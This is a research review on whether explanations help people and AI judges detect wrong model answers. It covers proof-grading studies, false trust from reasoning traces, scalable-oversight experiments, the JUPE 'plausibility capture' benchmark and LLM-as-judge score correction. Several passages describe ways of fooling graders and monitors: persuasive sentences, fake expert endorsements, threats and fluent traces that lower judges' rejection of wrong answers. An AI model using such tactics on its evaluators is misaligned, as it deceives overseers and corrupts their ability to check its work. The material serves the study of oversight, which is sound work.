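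Proofs allow a cleaner test because experts largely agree on which ones are valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges with experience of elite mathematics competitions, who graded more than 5,000 proofs by six models. In one part of the study, the judges saw only solutions whose final answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

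The models' proofs seldom included a warning that they might be wrong. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

Two human judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other. Weaker models were much less useful. Only 36% of the test proofs were valid, so a grader who rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were less accurate on those than on other models' proofs.

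AI graders can miss serious errors in a well-presented proof. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without reference material scored weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too high on a seven-point scale. When the researchers inspected the 20 cases where reference material made the most difference, 80% were polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. But Dekoninck and colleagues found little benefit from showing graders a correct solution, and GPT-5's accuracy barely changed. This difference may be because their graders only had to judge a proof valid or invalid.

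The AI grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* also made the opposite mistake, giving some fully correct proofs scores close to zero. In these cases, the model had tried one approach, abandoned it and started again with a valid proof. Human graders marked the final argument, but the AI grader penalised the abandoned attempt.

Marking instructions can address some of these problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces the prompt for AI judges on MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. The judges must follow a marking scheme written for the problem and give equivalent credit for a different but valid method. They must give only "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step without enough justification, and must not comment on the quality of the writing.

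## What human overseers do with explanations

An overseer who trusts an answer because of its explanation must be able to tell a good explanation from one that only reads well. Most research on models' written reasoning does not test whether people can. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that studies usually grade the reasoning on accuracy, faithfulness and coherence, which does not show whether it helps people evaluate an answer.

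### Exam problems that readers can follow but not solve

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer by solving the problem themselves. The participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

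Each of five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group read one-sided justifications by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth group read two-sided explanations, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

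In the table, "false trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column is calculated from the rounded acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 60% | 54% | 54% | 47% | 0.2 |
| Summary of trace | 59% | 66% | 51% | 56% | 44% | 0.4 |
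| One-sided justification | 66% | 74% | 58% | 58% | 44% | 0.4 |
| Full trace | 65% | 75% | 54% | 60% | 42% | 0.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57% | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% | 0.5 |

Traces seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Palod and colleagues' study, though they conclude that only two-sided explanations did so and that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative". Readers who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four.

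Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy and nearly the same d′. The main difference was that people accepted answers more readily with traces. The decision criterion works out at about −0.4 with traces and about −0.2 with either two-sided explanations or no explanation. Two-sided explanations would therefore be better where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, and traces where rejecting a right one is.

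The study also reports that traces and one-sided justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest in the group that saw only answers. Palod and colleagues suggest that these readers knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups.

Each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers comes from only about 100 verdicts, and the paper reports no significance tests. It also gives a second, slightly different set of rates, which would put d′ at 0.3 for summaries and 0.5 for one-sided justifications. Even if every verdict were independent, the gap of 0.4 in d′ between traces and the answer alone would have a margin of error of about ±0.5. So the experiment doesn't establish that traces are informative, but it gives no good reason to think that they only persuade.

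The effect of an explanation also depended on how well the reader knew the problem. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it given time, or could not solve it. The table shows how accurate their verdicts were.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it at once | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Summary of trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
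| One-sided justification | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Full trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Two-sided explanation | 62% | 64% | 57% |

None of the four kinds of explanation improved on the 80% accuracy that people who knew the solution had without one. People who could not solve the problem are closest to an overseer judging a model that knows more than she does. With one-sided justifications, they were barely more accurate than chance, and 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the same as with no explanation. False trust was lower with traces (44%) and two-sided explanations (46%). These subgroups are smaller still, because each condition's roughly 200 verdicts were split among the three levels.

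### Which explanations people find helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications but only 57% of the traces, even though R1 wrote the traces while working out its answer and a different model wrote the justifications.

The published percentages imply that a trace readers called helpful was weak evidence of a right answer. About 55% of the answers with traces that readers called helpful were right, compared with 44% of the answers with traces they called unhelpful. For one-sided justifications the figures were 51% and 47%, so a helpful rating was almost no evidence that the answer was right.

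Readers' verdicts matched their impressions of the traces far more closely than this evidence warranted. They accepted 87% of answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. But they rated each trace after judging its answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

An explanation's length can also influence an overseer's judgment without helping her tell whether the answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

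People who read the models' ordinary explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The probability each model assigned to its own answer separated them much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so most of the models' information about which answers were wrong did not reach the reader. Even 0.60 may overstate what people learned from the explanations, since they may have just recognised the harder questions.

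In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long versions had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But long explanations did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of the model's confidence, so the wording was often misleading.

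Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's own probability, so that "not sure" went with a low probability. With these responses, people's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than it had with the ordinary explanations. The analysis used a selection of existing data rather than a new trial, but it suggests that an accurate statement of doubt can help an overseer more than additional argument.

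The participants knew little about the exam material. When they answered the questions after seeing the model's response, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of explanations and source links separately. In the study, 308 people read answers to two-option questions from a fictional AI called Theta, then gave their own answers. Theta was right half the time. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

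| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues took surprising facts from children's books and kept the questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. On ordinary questions, people would do better in every row.

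Explanations alone made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The criterion fell from about −0.6 to −0.9, while the small rise in d′ was within the margin of error. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. These readers could not tell a sound justification from an unsound one, at least on questions chosen to defeat their intuition.

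When people saw links to sources but no explanation, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% to 77%, almost as high as with the answer alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one in every task that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because those who did were more careful. The links were better than an overseer can always expect, because every page was real and relevant and most were accurate.

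An explanation can also contain evidence against its own answer. Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though the explanations were one paragraph long and needed no special knowledge to check. They accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, but the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

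### Explanations alongside the evidence

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to leave the page to check a source, but Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence next to the answer. Their 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, an AI system's verdict on each claim, and the system's certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents that the system had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the system was more or less certain, and a third read no explanation. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

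People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation (3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but their decisions did not improve.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Rated helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 3.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 3.9 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 3.8 |

The differences in use between the groups were not statistically significant, and d′ is about 1.0 in all three. The 19 undergraduates who judged mathematics answers with and without justifications showed no improvement either. But in Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants without an explanation still had the documents, so the experiment tests what an explanation adds to the documents, not how useful it would be without them.

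The explanations may have saved participants some reading. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, which did about equally well. Reading less is a benefit if the explanation summarises the evidence correctly. Some participants compared the explanation with the evidence and said that a mismatch had exposed errors in the AI's logic.

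Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources from the documents, and some participants also tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the page showed whether a source was respectable.

The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis by one of its researchers, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The thesis distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions. In the study, people said the explanations were useful, but their decisions were no more accurate.

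### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

One well-known experiment seemed to show that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes, and then different questions alone. The questions came from MMLU, which consists mainly of exam questions, and QuALITY, which consists of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes to consult each story.

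| Questions | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Participants described asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether the assistant's answer changed, and learning to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. Bowman and colleagues called the results encouraging but not strong enough to justify using the method where mistakes would be serious. Only five people worked on each set, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person had done far better than the model without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, unlike most overseers.

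In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain on MMLU. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose someone knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. She will score about 57%, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did alone. Now suppose she takes the model's answer whenever she would have guessed. The model scored 57% when asked the MMLU questions directly, so if it does equally well on the ones she doesn't know, the pair will score

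0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

That matches the result for people working with the model, even though the calculation doesn't involve anyone evaluating an explanation. The exact match is partly luck, because a model probably does worse on questions that people find hard.

A team like this can outscore both the person and the model, but the person catches the model's mistakes only on questions she could have answered without it. She accepts every mistake on the other questions, where oversight matters most. If a later model correctly answers every question she could answer alone, she will catch no mistakes, and the team will score the same as the model alone.

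The transcripts fit this account. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they didn't consult the model at all. If cross-examination had produced the gain, one might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. But people also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that the questioning was useless. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and conversation length. The simple strategy can't explain the gain there, because participants could not have known the answers in advance. They reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the story, which let them check what it wrote.

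Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. A second group, who first read arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

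### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues gave overseers more time and outside sources in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

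For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each of two options. They then read GPT-4's answer and its supporting argument, revised their estimates, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look into.

Participants' final answers were correct 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

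After researching GPT-4's answer, people became more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some increase would be reasonable even without bias. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 80% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should raise the chance to 94%. If the search would expose only 10% of wrong answers, it should raise the chance to 77%. A non-expert with 20 minutes to research surgery is probably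 closer to the second case, but may not realise how unlikely her search was to expose a wrong answer.

Everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before starting their own research, so the results can't separate the effect of having an answer in mind from the effect of searches that were too weak to expose a mistake.

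## What AI judges do with explanations

In several experiments, people were more likely to accept a model's answer, right or wrong, after reading an explanation of it. Many AI judges show the same tendency. Cai and colleagues call this "plausibility capture", where a coherent explanation lowers the judge's threshold for accepting the answer it supports.

### The same answer with different explanations

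Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) from questions about medical scans, about charts, and about pictures in which models tend to see things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI judges then saw each image, question and answer, and rated the answer as definitely or probably correct or incorrect. They had no answer key, so they had to check the answer against the image.

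A model has no memory of its earlier verdicts, so each judge could rate the same answer many times with different explanations. The table gives averages over the 14 judges. A negative change in the criterion, c, means that the judges accepted answers more readily.

| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
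| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of a different answer | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. With a plain justification or a trace, they accepted about 70% of them and wrongly rejected about half as many correct answers. They became more willing to accept answers in general, but their average ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) showed no clear change. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest gain or loss is still possible.

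On these averages, an acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1.24 instead of 1.33), while a rejection became stronger evidence that it was wrong (2.4 instead of 1.8).

The shift affected confident verdicts too. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when the answer came with a plausible explanation. It did so 10% of the time when the explanation was empty, so chance variation between verdicts accounts for only a small part of the change.

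### Empty, mismatched and persuasive explanations

The empty explanation was a paragraph of filler that could accompany any image, with phrases such as "several key visual elements stand out". It made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't cause plausibility capture.

For the mismatched explanations, Cai and colleagues attached a reasoning trace from another question of the same type, so an answer about national income might come with reasoning about disease in Tajikistan. All 14 judges became stricter, so they were evidently reading the explanations. But they rejected many more answers, both correct and wrong, and d′ hardly changed. They seem to have responded to whether the explanation supported the answer, which is weak evidence that the answer is right. Ye and Durrett had found that a model's explanation usually led to its answer even when the answer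 was wrong.

The judges made some use of the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with blank ones for 11 judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. But in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), seeing the image barely improved judges' accuracy, and judges tended to favour the more informative of two answers even when it was less correct.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the persuasive arguments by reworking its traces with 41 techniques, including compliments, threats and expert endorsements. On average, these arguments swayed judges no more than a plain justification did. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings didn't correlate with how much the technique reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers. Threats reduced it by 15.2 percentage points and packing in information by 14.4. Each rewrite had to keep the evidence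 in the original trace, so the experiment doesn't show how rhetoric would affect judges without a plausible explanation.

### The judges that resisted

Explanations had the largest effect on the eight open-weight judges, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial judges. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

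Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. It became stricter by about the same small amount when the explanation was empty, so the content of the explanations had very little effect. This may be because it could reason a little before answering. Cai and colleagues set every commercial judge to its lowest reasoning level, which is higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the others.

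Explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising its d′ by 0.2 to 0.5. But an empty explanation also raised its d′ by 0.3, so much of the gain may not have come from the reasons given. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna rejected 75% of wrong answers without explanations and about 70% with them.

Explanations could mislead even a judge that was good at answering the questions itself. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of them correctly without help, the highest score of the 14 judges, but explanations still lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers by 8 to 10 percentage points. Luna answered only 47% of the questions correctly.

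Cai and colleagues tested this more directly with 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 77% when shown a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six percentage points. The rate did not fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or Luna. Because the judges were shown only wrong answers, the test cannot show whether the other judges became worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient.

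An explanation that points to real evidence can mislead judges further. In the everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the judges rejected 50%. The box marked that object's location accurately, but the object was the wrong one. The strongest judges again did much better. Plain justifications lowered the rejection rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Luna by at most 4.2 points, compared with an average of 20 points for the open-weight judges.

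A judge can also be accurate overall but weak on one kind of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer and a subtly flawed one, each with a short explanation. On a set of hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%. When the flaw was a missing qualification, it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

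### Long reasoning traces

The explanations in JUPE are only about 80 to 100 words long, but reasoning models often write much more. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how these longer traces affect judges. The judges saw a question and an answer, with or without the trace, and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. They could not reason in writing before replying.

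The table covers a set of short factual questions. The acceptance rates and d′ are calculated from the published percentages, counting "certain" as acceptance. In each pair, the first figure is without the trace and the second is with it.

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.0 → 0.6 |
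| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.6 → 0.4 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted far more wrong answers when it was given the trace. Tu and colleagues found the same in other small models. They conclude that strong judges are more selective and can use a trace to find errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's overall accuracy rose from 63% to 76% when it was given Qwen3-8B's traces.

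However, 77% of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would probably have gained accuracy. The three strong judges rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and d′ did not rise for any of them. The traces may have made them stricter for reasons unrelated to the errors. Tu and colleagues' printed examples contain many hesitant phrases, such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958."

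When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its traces misled strong judges. Without the traces, GPT-4o was very good at spotting wrong answers, but with them it accepted 87% of the wrong answers. This is worse than the shift in JUPE, because the judges also lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. A judge that resists a weak model's explanations may therefore still be misled by a stronger model's.

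On easy questions, where most answers are correct, a judge's accuracy can rise even as it accepts more of the wrong answers. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw its own traces, because it accepted almost every answer and 94% of them were right. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%, though the set included only 30 wrong answers.

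### Fluency and false statements

Tu and colleagues tested what in a trace sways judges by inserting four sentences of general knowledge unrelated to the question, such as one stating how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The sentences were true but interrupted the reasoning. In other versions, the researchers made some of them false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same in every version.

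| Judge | Original trace | True sentences added | One made false | Most or all made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

These figures are the share of all answers accepted when the sentences were inserted at the start of the trace. For every judge except Llama3-8B, the interruption affected acceptance a lot, and whether the inserted sentences were true mattered much less. GPT-4o accepted more answers with mostly false sentences than with true ones. Sentences at the end of the trace had less effect. GPT-4o accepted 39% of answers when true sentences were inserted there.

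Fluency clearly affects verdicts, even though a stray sentence about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on who sang a song. The evidence on factual accuracy is weaker. The false statements were irrelevant to the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges notice a false claim that the answer depends on. The results also cover only overall acceptance, so they don't show whether acceptance fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

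### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

A model, or a person who wants a better mark, can also address the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to mathematical solutions that contained deliberate errors. One version included a claim that an expert had checked the solution, and another included a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen AI judges, all now old models, scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

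The largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to the judge's past verdicts had the strongest effect. Combining two techniques raised one Qwen model's scores by up to 10.6%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable and that larger models were not reliably safer, but their figures for GPT-4o are more reassuring. Its scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and problem set and fell in the rest. Adding a claim that most people agreed with a solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six sets.

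Persuasive sentences therefore seem to affect judges' scores less than the solution itself does. Without any persuasion, the four judges with detailed results gave the flawed solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, although some of that may be fair credit for correct steps. This is consistent with JUPE, in which a plain justification changed the judges' assessments a lot and rhetoric didn't change them any further.

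### Warnings and other instructions

The cheapest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tested five single-sentence additions on ten judges that were reading persuasive explanations.

| Instruction added | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
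| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warnings had almost no effect. Asking for caution worked best on average, but most of the gain came from two small Gemma models, whose rejection rates for wrong answers each rose by about 22 percentage points. The other eight judges gained about two points on average, and two of them got slightly worse. Summarising the explanation raised one Qwen model's rejection rate for wrong answers from 16% to 31% but cut the largest Gemma model's from 29% to 20%.

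None of the instructions clearly improved the judges' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In every row, d′ calculated from the averages is between 0.5 and 0.6. Asking for caution raised the criterion, making judges less willing to accept answers, which undid part of the harm and part of the benefit. One of the Gemma models that improved so much also rejected 25% of correct answers, up from 10%.

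The instruction to "work out your own answer first" may deserve a better test, because the prompt also told judges to output only their verdict, which left most of them little or no room to work anything out. In a separate experiment, six open-weight judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Explanations then raised their ratings of wrong answers by about 11 points out of 100, compared with 14 when they answered directly. Hwang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to make one Qwen judge more vulnerable, because it repeated the persuasive language in its own justification. Stronger judges may gain more from reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues found that justifications made little difference to the accuracy of AI judges that could do so.

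Changing the question put to AI judges may help more than adding a warning. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated models' explanations of why a system had refused a request. The judges gave high marks to 84–89% of the explanations when asked whether the stated reasons were true, but their ratings barely tracked whether the explanations were faithful. GPT-6 Luna separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97) when asked instead whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed. A smaller Qwen model reached only 0.67 on the same question, so the judge's capability also matters.

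### What readier acceptance does to benchmark scores

Developers often report the share of a model's answers that an AI judge accepts as if it were the model's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's errors distort this score. If θ is the true accuracy, and H and F are the judge's hit rate and false-acceptance rate as before, the expected score is

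score = θ × H + (1 − θ) × F

Suppose two models each get half their answers right, but only one adds a plain justification. With the average rates from JUPE, the model without justifications scores 67% and the model with them scores 79%, a 12-point difference that comes entirely from the judge.

The gap in scores between more and less accurate models also shrinks. If both models explain their answers and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, their scores differ by only about three points.

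The distortion may be larger in practice, because many benchmarks give the judge the reasoning and answer in a single reply. When Cai and colleagues did this, explanations raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the judges saw the reasoning and the answer separately.

Anyone who knows H and F can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy:

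θ = (score − F) / (H − F)

The rates have to come from the same kind of output the judge is scoring. If a developer measured the rates on bare answers and applied them to the model that explains itself, the formula would give an accuracy of 111%. Even with the right rates, H − F is only 0.17 in this example, so a one-point error in the score shifts the estimated accuracy by about six points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a less obvious case in real data. On biology questions, one judge's H − F was 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could produce a confident estimate that ranked the better model lower. A fair comparison therefore needs a human-checked sample of each model's answers, shown to the judge with the same explanations as in the benchmark.

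## Verifiability: whether an explanation makes errors easier to find

Explanations often make people and AI judges more likely to accept an answer without making them better at spotting wrong ones. Sometimes they do help, and the main proposal is that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the reader check the answer.

### Routes through a maze

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the idea with a maze. An AI system has to say whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Checking a path takes time proportional to its length, while finding one may require trying every branch.

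Even in a maze, this check has limits. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may work. A drawn route also can't support the answer that no route exists. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid route to one of them doesn't show that it is the closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to all three would help, although a reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

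Most research at the time used a different kind of explanation, which showed what had influenced the system. For example, a system might call a film review positive and highlight a sentence praising the special effects, even though the review ends in disappointment. The highlight may accurately show why the system made its decision, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer. By contrast, a reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a single highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia.

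Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and looked for "complementary performance", where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Explanations clearly produced it in five tasks, the only five where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. This supports the theory but doesn't properly test it, because they classified the tasks after the results were known. Also, one of the five tasks came from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants may have gained on exam questions simply by answering what they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

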